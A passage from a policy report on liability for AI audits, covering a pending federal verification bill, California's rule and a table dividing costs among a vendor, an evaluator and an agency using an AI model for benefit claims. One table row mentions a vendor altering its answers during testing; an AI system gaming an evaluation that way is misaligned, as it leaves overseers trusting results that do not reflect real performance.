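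A similar federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no legal protection for developers that pass verification. The bill went to House committees in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still pending.

California's final rule is better than the original because it lets a court consider how good the audit was. Fully shielding the vendor from liability would be especially harmful if the evaluator's liability had a low cap. If the $20 million defect caused injuries, a shielded vendor would pay nothing and the evaluator would pay $400,000, so the agency and the injured people would bear the other $19.6 million in losses. An agency can avoid part of this problem by stating in the vendor's contract that a favourable evaluation does not reduce the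 vendor's obligations.

### Who pays for which failure

In the benefits example, the agency should compensate applicants first, so that they don't have to wait while three organisations argue. It can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The table shows how the contracts could divide the cost.

| Failure | Who bears the cost | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads fewer than 98% of payslip figures correctly | Vendor | Up to the cap in the vendor's contract |
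| The vendor changes the model without telling the agency | Vendor | No cap if it concealed the change |
| The vendor alters its answers during the test | Vendor | No cap |
| The firm carelessly leaves out files that the test plan required | Evaluator, with the vendor paying its share for the fault itself | Up to €3 million for the evaluator |
| The firm reports tests it never ran or hides a conflict of interest | Evaluator | No cap |
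| The report contains invented references | Evaluator | Free correction and a refund; damages if the agency relied on them and lost money |
| A rare fault escapes careful testing | Agency | It can claim from the vendor if the fault breaches the vendor's contract |
| The fault lies outside the scope | Agency | Vendor pays if it knew of the fault and kept quiet |
| The agency withholds records that would have revealed the fault | Agency | Evaluator must have disclosed the refusal |
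| The agency ignores a finding or keeps using an expired opinion | Agency | Vendor still answers for faults in its product |
| Caseworkers handle 40 files a day and stop checking | Agency | Evaluator pays a share if it tested at 40 files and misreported the result |
| The head of the agency sets a limit that is too loose | Agency | None |
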